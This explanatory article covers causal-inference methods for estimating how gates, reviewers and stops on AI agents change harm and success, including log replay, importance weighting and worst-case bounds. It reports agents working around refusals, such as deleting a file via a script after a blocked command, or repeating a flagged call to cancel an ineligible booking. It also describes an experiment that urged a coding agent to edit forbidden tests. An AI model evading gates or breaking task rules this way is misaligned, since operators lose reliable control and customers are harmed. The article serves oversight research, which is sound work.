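# Estimating the effect of interventions on AI agents: log replay, re-runs and randomised trials

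## What the effect of an intervention on an agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as searching a database, running code or sending an e-mail. An intervention is a deliberate change to what an agent is doing or to the rules it works under, such as blocking an action, passing it to a reviewer, cutting an attempt short, or swapping the model for a cheaper one. The effect of an intervention is how much better or worse things go because of it. Estimating that effect is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what an action changes, as opposed to what merely tends to occur alongside it. Causal inference is decades older than AI agents, but agents add a complication because they react to interventions. If one action is blocked, the agent tries another, so everything after the block may differ from anything on record.

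### Runs, logs and interventions

For example, a customer might ask a retailer's customer-service agent to cancel one of two recent orders. The agent looks the customer up by e-mail address, fetches the order details, proposes a call to the cancellation tool and then replies to the customer. The attempt, from first message to end, is a run, which papers also call an episode or a trajectory.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured records that software attached to the agent writes while the agent works. According to the survey, a log can contain the inputs and results of each operation (what the agent passed to a tool and what came back), the state of the agent and its surroundings, timing and cost, any reasoning the agent wrote out, and the permissions it held. Logging tools differ in which of these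 they record, but none can record what the agent would have done if something else had happened at some step.

The bluntest intervention is to stop the run. Operators usually automate this with a gate, a rule that allows or blocks each proposed action. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second model scores every proposed tool call for risk, and the gate blocks any call whose score exceeds a threshold. A stopping gate ends the run at the first blocked action, while a retry gate refuses the action and lets the agent continue. With a retry gate, the customer-service agent might read the refusal, ask which order the customer meant, and propose a different cancellation.

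A reviewer can replace an action as well as refuse it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a retail agent much like the one above. A stronger model reviews the agent's proposed calls and can approve a call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates a retail back office in which a supervisor may step in once per run, before an irreversible action such as a refund or an e-mail, and replace it with a single action of its own.

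Other interventions leave the proposed action alone. One is to send the agent a message. Sawarni and colleagues sent a coding agent either a neutral note or a text urging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade, after failed submissions. They wanted to find when hostile input does the most damage, so not every intervention is meant to help. Another intervention is to change a component. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, replaced a small model with a larger one partway through software-repair runs, and also did the reverse.

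A stop differs from the other interventions because it leaves no further behaviour to predict. After a refusal, a replacement, a message or a new model, the agent keeps working, often from input that is not in the log.

### Two outcomes, only one of them seen

In the earlier example, the agent proposes to cancel an order. Let Y be 1 if the customer's request is handled correctly and 0 if not. Y(1) is the value of Y if a reviewer checks the call, and Y(0) is its value if the call goes through without review. These are the run's two potential outcomes, and the effect of the review on this run is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If the agent picked the wrong order and the reviewer would catch the mistake, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If the call was right, the effect is 0 if the reviewer would approve it and −1 if the reviewer would change it to a wrong one.

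We can never observe the same run both with and without a review. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, and also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The effect of review compared with direct execution is therefore different from its effect compared with a stopping gate. When a run contains many tool calls, the effect of reviewing one also depends on what reviewers do with the later ones. The definition of an effect must also specify the outcome. Zhao and colleagues track task failure, harm and cost separately, which is useful because a gate that prevents harm can easily prevent the task from getting done.

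Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume stability. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off concludes that the switch controls the light because they assume nothing else relevant has changed in between. If the bulb had been flickering by itself, they could no longer be confident. Restoring an agent to a saved state and running it with and without the intervention relies on the same assumption, which can fail because a language model can produce different text from the same input. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) makes the point with a headache. Someone who skipped aspirin yesterday and stayed in pain, then took it today and recovered, has not observed both potential outcomes, because today's headache might have gone away anyway.

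The other way gives up on the single run and asks about the average:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E means the average over all runs of interest. We can estimate the right-hand side without seeing both outcomes for any one run, because some runs can supply the first average and others the second. However, the average can hide effects on individual runs. If a review makes one in ten cancellations succeed that would otherwise have failed, and another one in ten fail that would otherwise have succeeded, its average effect is zero.

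### Why reviewed and unreviewed runs do not compare

A company with a large log can get the effect of review badly wrong if it subtracts the success rate of the unreviewed runs from that of the reviewed runs. In the invented example below, the company has 2,000 logged runs, half of them routine requests and half hard ones, and its staff spent most of their reviewing time on the hard ones.

| Requests | Successes among reviewed runs | Successes among unreviewed runs | Difference |
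|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | +5 points |
| Hard | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | +10 points |
| All | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | −15 points |

Review goes with more success on routine requests and on hard ones, yet a manager who reads only the bottom row would abolish it. Holland's term for the bottom-row figure is the prima facie effect. It splits into two parts:

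E[Y | reviewed] − E[Y | unreviewed] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | reviewed] + { E[Y(0) | reviewed] − E[Y(0) | unreviewed] }

The first part is the effect of review on the reviewed runs. The part in braces is the gap there would have been between the two groups without any review. Suppose that, within each type of request, staff chose at random which runs to review. Without review, the reviewed group would then have succeeded 58% of the time (a fifth of it at 90%, four fifths at 50%), so review raised its success by 9 points. But the unreviewed group succeeded 82% of the time, 24 points above 58%, because its requests were easier. The observed difference between the groups is therefore 9 − 24 = −15 points, while the true effect, averaged over all 2,000 runs, is +7.5 points.

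Difficulty is a confounder here because it influences both who gets the intervention and how things turn out. The reversal of sign also occurs in real data. Ding reproduces a well-known medical case in which open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients and a small puncture in 83%. Yet open surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons had used open surgery on 77% of the patients with large stones and 24% of those with small ones.

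The bias can also favour the intervention. In a simulation by Ding, a treatment lowers patients' outcomes by about half a unit on average, but an all-knowing doctor gives it only to patients it will not harm. The treated patients do better than the untreated by more than two units. When a second doctor assigns the same treatment by coin flip, the estimated effect is −0.55, close to the true average. Similarly, if a reviewer stepped in only where the fix was obvious, review would look more effective than it is.

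Data from working agents suggest that task complexity can bias a naive estimate of an intervention's effect in either direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, which would make interruptions look harmful. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, however, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex ones. A naive comparison there would attribute to human involvement some of the success that came from easier tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users, who may bring more of the complex work, give agents more freedom. If so, the user's experience is a second confounder.

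Splitting the runs by difficulty corrected the estimate in the invented example because the log recorded difficulty. A real reviewer may react to something the log doesn't record, such as a customer's tone or a hunch, and splitting the runs by the recorded fields won't correct the estimate then.

### Four assumptions

Sawarni and colleagues list the four standard conditions from statistics under which data from agents identify a causal effect, meaning that the data determine a single value for it.

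Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a reviewed run is the outcome that "review", as defined, produces. So "review" needs a precise definition. Ding's example of an ill-defined treatment is a lower body mass index, which a person can reach by diet, exercise or surgery, with different consequences for health. Similarly, an estimate of the effect of review by a strong model that reasons at length about every call does not apply to review by an employee who clicks "approve" at the end of a shift.

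The second assumption is random, or as-if-random, assignment. Among runs that look alike in everything recorded before the decision, whether a run got the intervention must be unrelated to how it would have turned out with or without it. Assigning the intervention by coin flip guarantees this, even for factors nobody recorded. Without randomisation, somebody has to argue that the assumption is met, because the log cannot show whether it holds.

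The data must also have overlap, or positivity, which means that every action the new rule would take had some chance of being taken when the data were collected. A retailer that sends every refund above $500 to a reviewer has no unreviewed large refunds to learn from, however many years of logs it keeps. Data on retry gates often lack overlap completely. Zhao and colleagues worked from logs made under a gate that lets every call through, so the logs contain no refused calls.

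The last assumption is no interference, meaning that an intervention in one run does not alter the outcome of another. Ding's example of a violation is the flu shot, which also protects the friends of the person who gets it. Agents interfere with one another through whatever they share. If a reviewer blocks one agent from selling the last kettle in the warehouse, another agent can sell it. If reviewers take on twice as many calls, all the agents' customers wait longer. Randomising runs does not prevent interference or fix a badly defined treatment.

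### What happens to the rest of the run

Even a perfectly defined intervention leaves open what it would have changed in a given run. Suppose the retailer considers refusing all refunds above $50. In a logged run, the agent refunded $80 at step six, e-mailed the customer at step seven that the money was on its way, and got a thank-you. Under the new rule, the agent would have refused the refund at step six. We call this step the first deviation, because it is the first at which the old and new rules lead to different actions. We call whatever the agent does afterwards the continuation.

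Log replay applies the new rule to a recorded run without running the agent again, and keeps the rest of the run as recorded. It takes almost no compute. In this example, it produces a run in which the agent announces a refund that never took place and the customer thanks it. A gate that stops the run avoids this form of the problem, so Zhao and colleagues separate logged runs that the new rule leaves alone or stops from those in which the agent would continue after the rule intervenes.

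A different question is what would happen if the agent continued after the refusal. It might offer a voucher or hand the case to a person. It might also pay two refunds of $40, which obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. Answering this question requires a re-run that restores the state just before step six, applies the refusal and lets the agent continue. Canale and Soulis do this with replacement actions. They also include a placebo re-run, in which the agent repeats its original action, because an agent given a second try sometimes recovers without help. The customer has to be simulated in a re-run, since the original one is no longer there to reply.

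The retailer probably cares most about what would happen if the whole system ran live under the new rule. Customers might learn to split large claims into smaller ones, and the staff who receive the handed-over cases might fall behind. An agent whose instructions mention the limit might stop proposing large refunds, so the gate would have an effect without ever firing. Only a live trial, which randomly assigns working agents to the intervention or the control condition, captures these reactions, and only if they occur within the trial.

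Researchers disagree about which of these questions can be answered with few resources. Zhao and colleagues hold that logs alone can determine the effects of some changes and that targeted re-runs can determine most of the rest. Gonuguntla argues that replay goes wrong as soon as a model changes mid-run, because the rest of the recording comes from a run that would no longer happen. Canale and Soulis treat the re-run with its placebo as the ground truth for scoring a proposed fix. Supporters of simulated users expect that showing different interventions to identical artificial customers will give a controlled comparison, while *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) objects that such an experiment is really an observational study. Sawarni and colleagues would randomise at each decision within a run and estimate many effects from the same data, without replay. Arena, a platform that ranks AI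 models by how they perform for its users, randomly assigns components of live agents to real sessions. Sceptics doubt that any of these estimates will last, since agents, users and operators all adapt to the rule under study.

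## The case for using logs

Most companies that run agents already keep logs, so logs are the natural place to start when estimating the effect of a proposed intervention. Applying a new rule to old runs exposes no customers to the rule, and testing fifty candidate rules this way is nearly as easy as testing one. A live trial, as Zhao and colleagues point out, exposes users to the risk being assessed. Web companies had other practical reasons to prefer logs long before AI agents existed. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) wrote that live tests take a lot of engineering work, can annoy users, and are hard to repeat because online metrics vary so much over time.

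Logs can also be enough to determine what a change would do if some of the old rule's decisions were random, or if the change only ends runs and never redirects them.

### Keeping only the events that match

Li and colleagues worked on the part of the Yahoo! front page that showed each visitor one featured news article from a pool of about 20. The log recorded which article was shown, whether the visitor clicked on it, and some facts about the visitor. A new recommendation rule would often have picked a different article, and the log has no record of whether the visitor would have clicked on that one.

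They solved this by discarding those visits. The replay goes through the log in order and checks which article the new rule would show each visitor. If it is the article the visitor actually saw, the replay keeps the event and counts any click. Otherwise, it skips the event and does not use it to update the new rule.

This works because Yahoo! picked articles at random for part of its traffic. With K articles in the pool, the new rule's choice matches the displayed article once in K visits on average, whoever the visitor is and whether or not they would click. The events that replay keeps are therefore a fair sample of the visits the new rule would have handled live. Li and colleagues proved that any sequence of events is as likely to occur in the replay as live, even if the rule learns from clicks as it runs. Keeping T events takes K × T logged ones on average, so a log of 40 million visits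 with 20 articles shrinks to about 2 million.

Yahoo! tested the method against live traffic for ten days in November 2009 by running one rule on a separate group of visitors. The replayed click rate was very close to the live one on each day, but only after Li and colleagues corrected for repeat visits. Live visitors kept seeing the same winning article, which plausibly made them less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group mostly saw something new. Counting consecutive views of one article as a single visit removed the discrepancy. The problem is much worse in agent runs because every action changes what the agent reads next, and no way of counting will remove that effect.

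### Weighting whole runs

For runs with several decisions, the standard tool is importance weighting. It uses every logged run, but counts a run more heavily if the new rule would make it more likely. The probability of a run is a product of many factors: the customer's request, the agent's messages, the tools' responses and the rule's own decisions. If we divide the run's probability under the new rule by its probability under the old one, every factor that the change leaves alone cancels out. What remains is the run's weight:

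w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)]

Here T is the number of decisions in the run, a_t is the decision at step t, h_t is everything that happened before it, and π is the probability that the rule makes that decision. The estimated success rate under the new rule is the average of w × Y over all logged runs, where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

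Suppose a retailer's agent makes three tool calls per run, and the retailer has been flipping a coin to decide whether a reviewer checks each call. The retailer now wants to know how runs would go if it reviewed each call with probability 0.8. A reviewed call contributes 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 to the weight, and an unreviewed call contributes 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A run with reviews on the first and third calls thus has a weight of 1.6 × 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.024. With invented results for 800 logged runs, the calculation looks like this:

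| Reviewed calls in the run | Logged runs | Success rate | Weight per run | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 90% | 4.096 | 409.6 |
| 2 | 300 | 80% | 1.024 | 307.2 |
| 1 | 300 | 70% | 0.256 | 76.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 0.064 | 6.4 |

In the log, 600 of the 800 runs succeeded, or 75%. Multiplying each success rate by the total weight in its row and adding the results gives 672 weighted successes out of 800, so the estimate for the new rule is 84%. This estimate requires no new runs or knowledge of how the agent chooses its words, because the same agent worked under both rules and its probabilities cancel.

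If the new rule reviewed every call, the two ratios would be 2 and 0. Runs with three reviews would get a weight of 8 and all others a weight of 0. This is the Yahoo! method applied to whole runs.

### Why the weights explode

The example works because the runs are short. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of weighting for language-model outputs, ties the variance of the estimate to the average squared weight. In the retailer's case, the average squared ratio for one call is (1.6² + 0.4²) / 2 = 1.36, so the average squared weight for a run of T calls is 1.36 to the power T. That is about 2.5 for three calls, 22 for ten and 220,000 for forty. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of logged runs by the average squared weight gives the equivalent number of live runs. The retailer's 800 logged runs are about as informative as 318 live runs at three calls and 37 at ten. At forty calls,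 it would take about 220,000 logged runs to match a single live one, because nearly all the weight falls on the few runs that happened to get reviews at almost every step.

Known ways of reducing the variance are of limited help. A common one is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, but *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) showed that the variance still grows exponentially with the length of the run. Another is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this does not always reduce the variance. This second method cannot help when the only reward comes at the end of the run, because every decision comes before it.

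Small changes are much easier to evaluate. If the retailer raised the probability of review from 0.5 to only 0.55, the average squared ratio would be 1.01 per call, and 800 logged runs of forty calls would be about as informative as 537 live ones. Problems with a single decision per case are also manageable. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from completed A/B tests, which assign users to different versions at random, to rank new assignment rules before launch. It combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. The resulting "doubly robust" estimate converges on the right answer if either the model or the assignment probabilities are correct. The paper still treats the ranking as a way to screen candidates, not as a guarantee of live performance.

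A bigger obstacle is that most agent logs contain no randomisation and so lack overlap. If a gate always makes the same decision at a given score, calculating the weight for a rule that decides otherwise would mean dividing by zero. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes filling such gaps with a limited number of new trials aimed at the missing situations. Even where there was some randomness, the probabilities may be unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which aims to evaluate entirely new agents, treats the old probabilities as unknown because a log may mix several models, prompts and versions.

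### Runs that agree, stop or continue

Zhao and colleagues handle the lack of randomisation by separating out the runs that a new rule would stop, since these have no continuation to predict. They apply the old and new rules to each recorded run, step by step, until the two first differ, and sort the runs into three groups. In an agreeing run, the rules never differ, so the logged outcome still applies. In a stopped run, the new rule ends the run where they first differ. In a continuing run, the new rule acts differently from the old one and the agent carries on.

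For the probability of harm, their formula amounts to:

P_new(harm) = P_old(harm and agree) + E_old[b × 1(stop)] + P_new(harm and continue)

The first term is the share of logged runs that agree and were harmful. In the second term, 1(stop) equals 1 for runs that the new rule would stop and 0 for all others, and b is the probability of harm that the operator assigns to a stopped run, including any harm done before the stop. The average is over the logged runs. The third term depends on behaviour that the log may not contain. It is usually nonzero for a retry gate, but it is zero for a stopping gate, so the log and the operator's value for b are then enough to calculate the answer.

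The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Nothing else changes. The model, the tools, the users and the software that serves the model all behave as they did when the log was made. An unannounced update to a model behind an unchanged name would violate this.
- The agent does not anticipate the change, as it might if its instructions mentioned the gate.
- The operator declares what a stop is worth. No run in the log ends with a stop, so this value has to come from outside.
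- The records allow both rules to run again on the same inputs, with the same decisions each time.

The paper's toy example has a run with four tool calls, which the monitoring model scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 for risk. A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 lets the first two calls through and ends the run before the third executes. Under Zhao and colleagues' valuation, the run now counts as a failed task, keeps the harm and cost from the first two calls, and adds no later harm. The gate would therefore have prevented harm at the fourth call, but not at the second.

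One log can be used to evaluate many gates. With a threshold of 0.98 the replay would match the log, and with a threshold of 0.15 the run would stop at the second call. A log recorded under a strict gate cannot be used to evaluate a more permissive one, because it does not show what the blocked calls would have done. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise operators to log under the most permissive gate that is safe and use replay to evaluate stricter ones.

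### How replayed stops compare with live ones

Zhao and colleagues compared replay with live stopping gates in three settings. In two, agents worked in a bash sandbox, an isolated computer they controlled through typed commands, and harm meant breaking rules such as a ban on network access. In the third, a customer-service agent handled airline bookings, and harm meant changing a booking against the airline's written policy.

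| Setting | Runs | Harm rate from replay | Harm rate with a live gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, smaller agent | 1,000 logged, 1,000 live | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Bash, stronger agent | 1,400 pairs | 23.0–23.3% | 22.4–22.6% |
| Airline bookings | 1,200 pairs | 46.25% | 46.17% |

The ranges reflect a few runs whose outcomes are unknown because of a disk fault. In every setting, the 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within the preregistered margin of 3 percentage points from zero. That margin is loose for the airline, where the gate lowered harm by only about 5 points, from 51.2%. An error of 3 points would have been more than half the effect, but the actual estimates differed by far less.

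These results are good evidence that the replay procedure works, but weaker evidence that its assumptions hold in a real company. The agents never saw the gate, a stop ended the run, and the researchers controlled the environment. Zhao and colleagues classify the comparisons as implementation checks. A company would have to argue separately that its tools, users and models stayed the same.

Anyone using the logs would also have to justify the value they assign to a stopped run. In the first setting, the gate stopped 372 of the 1,000 logged runs before any harm occurred, and the 3.9% figure counts all of them as harmless. But a user might finish the job by hand and make the same mistake. Logs collected under the old gate can't show how often stopped runs lead to harm later, however many logs there are. If a fraction p of the stopped runs did, the total would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, which passes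 10% once p exceeds about 0.16.

Long runs make importance weights unreliable but have little effect on replay of a stopping gate, because replay requires only the point at which the gate would first have fired, not a product of probabilities. In a log of 600 bash runs with a limit of 40 steps, the replayed harm rate under a stopping gate was 4.3% at 15 steps and stayed there up to the limit. The rate would be 6.7% if every run with an unknown outcome was harmful.

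### What the log has to record

Whether a log is sufficient also depends on which fields it records. Many logs would record that the toy run was harmful but not when the harm occurred. A run with harm at the second call would then look identical to one with harm at the fourth, although the gate would prevent harm in only one of them.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of not recording when harm occurred, using 300 bash runs that they had not used to choose the gate. They calculated a certified ceiling, the upper limit on the harm rate that the data support with 95% confidence. When the log recorded harm at each step, 12 of the 300 runs counted as harmful under the gate and the ceiling was 6.4%. Without the timing, 37 of the same runs had to count as harmful, because the harm might have come before the gate stopped the run, and the ceiling rose to 15.9%. A company that tolerates harm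 in at most 10% of runs could approve the gate with the first log but not with the second.

Adding more runs without recording their timing would not fix this. If the proportions stayed the same, the ceiling would fall only towards 37 in 300, or about 12%. In general, two runs should have identical records in the log only if they contribute equally to the estimate. For a stopping gate, the log normally needs to include the risk score, harm and cost at each step, along with the final outcome.

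Some of these fields can be recovered afterwards. In the airline setting, the state of the booking database depends only on the agent's tool calls, so running the harm checker over the logged calls recovered the timing in all 1,200 runs. In the bash setting, the researchers recalculated 3,589 risk scores with the monitoring model, and all of them matched the originals. A company whose monitor always gives the same input the same score could leave the scores out of the log, provided it keeps the inputs.

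### Replayed stops in training

Log replay can also help to choose which interventions are worth the resources of a live test. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) used it to plan a stopping rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts each task many times and training reinforces what the more successful attempts did. Generating the attempts takes most of the computation. The paper's model, Precog-RM, compares an unfinished attempt with finished ones at the same task and predicts whether it will succeed. When the prediction is confident enough, the system ends the attempt and uses the predicted outcome as the reward.

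Before trying this live, the researchers replayed it on completed attempts from three ordinary training runs. The log contained each attempt's true ending, so they could check how often the predictions for stopped attempts were right, which is impossible once an attempt has really been stopped. They compared a "rolling" set of finished attempts, which builds up during training, with a "permanent" set, which another model generated in advance. At settings where 84% of the predictions were right, the permanent set would have saved 47.5% of the compute and the rolling set 24.5%. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the predicted rewards were on average only 0.04 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers went ahead without a correction.

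In live training, six versions of the rule saved between 10.1% and 63.0% of the compute. As in the replay, the permanent set saved more than the rolling set, at 63.0% against 35.5% with a threshold of 0.7 and no attempts exempt from stopping. One live version saved 47.3%, almost exactly the 47.5% in the replay, but this does not confirm the replay's forecast, because Gill and colleagues matched the replayed figures by accuracy and set the live ones by threshold.

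The replay could not show how good the trained agent would be. Ordinary training raised its success rate on test tasks from 20.8% to 35.0%. The version that saved 10.1% of the compute reached 35.6%, the one that saved 47.3% reached 31.9%, and the one that saved 63.0% reached only 28.3%, so its gain was little more than half the usual one. With three training runs per version and standard deviations of 2 to 6 points, the smaller differences may be noise. The replay could not capture these effects because every attempt in the log came from an agent trained on true outcomes. In live training, the agent keeps training after an attempt is stopped, so a wrong prediction changes the agent that makes the next attempts.

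## When replay overstates what an intervention would do

Developers of guardrails already use replay to evaluate gates that can only stop a run. *SafeMCP* (2026), which proposes a defence for tool-using agents, scored most of the competing defences this way, on recorded runs of 144 test cases.

Many gates let the agent continue after a refusal, however. The gate in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, refuses an action, explains why, and gives the agent two more attempts before ending the run. With another attempt, an agent may cause the same harm in a different way. A replay that treats the first refusal as the end of the run counts that harm as prevented and overstates the gate's effect.

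### Why replay gives an upper bound

Suppose a company has 1,000 recorded runs without a gate, of which 100 caused harm. In a replay, a new gate blocks all 100 before the harm occurs. If a block ended the run, the gate would prevent harm in all 100. But the agent may keep working after a refusal and, in 40 of those runs, do the same damage another way, such as deleting a file from inside a script after the gate refused the delete command. The gate would then prevent harm in only 60.

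To see why the error goes in this direction, we can split the share of harmful runs in the log into three parts:

P_log = a + e + l

Here a is the share of runs that cause harm without ever triggering the gate, e is the share in which harm occurs before the first block, and l is the share in which harm occurs only at or after the first block. Replay that ends each run at the block removes l, so it predicts a harm rate of a + e. If the agent can continue, the actual rate is

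P_live = a + e + c

where c is the share of runs that were harmless up to the first block and in which the agent caused harm afterwards. The harm that the gate prevents is therefore

P_log − P_live = l − c

Since c is a share of runs, it cannot be negative, so the gate prevents harm in at most a share l of runs. In the example, l is 10% and c is 4%, so the gate prevents harm in 6% of runs.

The runs that make up c can include runs that were harmless in the log. Suppose the gate also blocks 50 of the company's 900 harmless runs by mistake. A refusal could push the agent into a risky workaround in those runs too. In the worst case, all 150 blocked runs would end in harm, and the gate would raise the harm rate from 10% to 15%, although replay predicted a fall to zero. An upper bound on the gate's benefit therefore does not show that the gate reduces harm.

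The derivation assumes that whatever the agent does after the block can only add harm. This is true if "harm" means that the agent broke a rule at any point in the run, but it may be false if the company judges harm by the final state of its records. An agent that has charged a customer twice might respond to a later refusal by checking its work and refunding one of the charges. The agent's actions after the block would then remove harm, and the gate could prevent more than l.

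The derivation also assumes that a and e are the same with and without the gate. An agent that anticipates the gate may behave more carefully from the start, which can make the true effect larger than the replay estimate.

The bound applies only to replay that ends the run at the block and counts no harm after that point. Replay that skips the blocked call and keeps the rest of the recording can overstate or understate the intervention's effect.

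### Two retry gates on paper and live

Zhao and colleagues tested how accurate these readings of a log are. They recorded 7,200 runs of the stronger of their two bash agents without a gate, and 34.45% caused harm. They then ran two retry gates live on the same tasks, 7,200 times each, with both gates allowing two retries. Gate 1 blocked only calls with very high risk scores, while gate 2 had a lower threshold and blocked far more.

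| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs with at least one blocked call | 14% | 41% |
| Predicted harm if a refusal ends the run | 24.45% | 10.02% |
| Predicted harm if the blocked call is skipped and the rest kept | 31.08% | 19.04% |
| Predicted harm if the gate is ignored | 34.45% | 34.45% |
| Harm with the live gate | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Replay that counts a refusal as a stop predicts that gate 1 will lower the harm rate by 10.0 percentage points. The live gate lowered it by 5.7 points, so the prediction overstated the reduction by a factor of about 1.8. For gate 2, the predicted reduction was 24.4 points and the actual one was 17.9, a factor of about 1.4. Chance does not explain these gaps, since the 95% confidence intervals for the difference between live and predicted harm run from 3.6 to 5.1 points for gate 1 and from 5.8 to 7.2 points for gate 2.

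Ignoring the gate errs in the opposite direction, since it assumes that refusals have no effect. Skipping the blocked calls gives the closest estimate for both gates, but it overestimates live harm by 2.3 and 2.5 points. The error is large for gate 1, where the predicted reduction is only 3.4 points instead of 5.7.

### What the log alone can establish

Nobody could have known from the log which reading would come closest, because the log contains no refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate worst-case bounds, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for data with missing outcomes. Instead of guessing how each unfinished run would have ended, the analyst first gives all of them the best possible outcome and then the worst. In the notation above, this gives

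a + e ≤ P_live ≤ a + e + m

where m is the share of runs that are still harmless at the first block and have at least one step left. In the invented example, a and e are zero and m is 15%, so the harm rate under the gate could be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

For the two real gates, the log is consistent with a harm rate of 24.4% to 34.5% under gate 1 and 10.0% to 45.1% under gate 2. The lower bounds assume the agent gives up after a refusal, and the upper bounds assume it breaks the rules whenever a refusal leaves it a step to do so. Based on the log alone, gate 1 could lower harm by up to 10 points or have no effect, and gate 2 could lower it by up to 24 points or raise it by up to 11.

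These ranges reflect missing information about the agent, so a larger log would not narrow them. Longer runs tend to widen them, because the gate has more chances to fire. In Zhao and colleagues' log of 600 runs with a weaker agent, the range for a retry gate was 1.8% to 3.0% when they counted only the first step and 4.3% to 47.3% over 40 steps.

The operator can narrow the range by assuming that a refusal never turns a harmless run into a harmful one. Under that assumption, gate 2 cannot raise the harm rate, and the upper end of the range falls from 45.1% to 34.45%. The operator would need evidence from outside the log to defend the assumption, since a refused agent may well try something riskier. Zhao and colleagues instead re-ran the blocked runs from saved points, which brought their estimates within a percentage point of the live harm rate.

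Ray (2026) derives the same limit in a theoretical treatment of guardrails, *What Can Be Enforced?*. A developer can measure two error rates on a fixed set of proposed actions: how often the guardrail blocks a permitted action, and how often it misses a forbidden one. If blocking an action has no influence on what the agent proposes later, the best achievable combinations of these error rates determine exactly how much safety a developer can get for a given amount of wrongly blocked work. Ray shows that when blocks influence later proposals, neither the error rates nor runs without the guardrail necessarily determine that trade-off. For example, two agents might behave identically until the first refusal, after which one apologises and stops while the other looks for a workaround. Their logs without the guardrail would look the same, but the guardrail would be much more effective on the first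 agent. To calculate the trade-off, the developer needs a model of how the agent responds to being blocked.

### Why the error is larger for some gates than others

The size of the overstatement depends on how often a refused agent finds another route to harm. We can estimate this for Zhao and colleagues' two gates from where live harm fell within each gate's range. If the runs that a gate never blocked behaved as they did in the log, about 43% of the unfinished runs under gate 1 ended in harm, compared with about 19% under gate 2. This is probably because the gates block different kinds of runs. The figures imply that nearly all the runs gate 1 interrupted before any harm had gone on to cause harm in the log, while gate 2 also interrupted many that had stayed harmless.

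How much replay overstates an intervention's effect also depends on the agent and the task. With the weaker bash agent, replay that counted refusals as stops predicted a harm rate of 2.3% under a retry gate, and the live rate was 3.0%. The agent seldom did damage after a refusal, although the log alone could not rule out a harm rate as high as 42.2%.

In the airline setting, by contrast, replay predicted that a retry gate would lower harm from 51.2% to 46.25%. The live rate was 49.8%, a reduction of 1.4 points instead of 5, so replay overstated the reduction by a factor of about 3.6. That factor is very uncertain, because with 1,200 runs a reduction of 1.4 points could easily be noise. But the live stopping gate with the same threshold achieved the full 5 points, which suggests that most of the retry gate's benefit disappeared because the agent could try again.

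All these gates rely on a second model's risk score, and that model may rate a harmful action as low-risk. The agent has fewer ways around a gate that checks directly for the forbidden outcome. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested such a gate with simulated airline customers in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* A language model turned the airline's written policy into 16 rules, and the gate checked each proposed booking change against these rules and the booking database. In 100 runs without the gate, the agent made 26 changes that broke a rule. With the gate it made none, as replay would predict, because the gate also refuses any forbidden change the agent tries after a refusal.

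Zhang and colleagues also tried a softer version of the gate, which refused a forbidden change once and told the agent that the same call would go through if repeated. An analyst who treated the first refusal as final would again have predicted zero forbidden changes. In the live runs, the agent received 30 of these notices, repeated the call nine times, and made eight changes that still broke a rule. In one run, it cancelled an ineligible booking as a goodwill gesture because the simulated customer had said that a colleague had promised the cancellation. The softer gate reduced forbidden changes from 26 to eight, a drop of 18, so the predicted drop of 26 was about 1.4 times the actual one.

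Even a strict gate may leave other routes to harm open if harm includes more than its rules cover. Zhang and colleagues also counted runs in which the agent made any booking change that was not part of the correct solution, and found 54 in 100 runs without the gate. In a replay of those runs, the gate fired in 24, so it could prevent at most 24 of the 54. With the gate live, the count fell by 19, to 35. That reduction is within the limit of 24, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 30, so the experiment is too small to measure how much replay overstates the effect.

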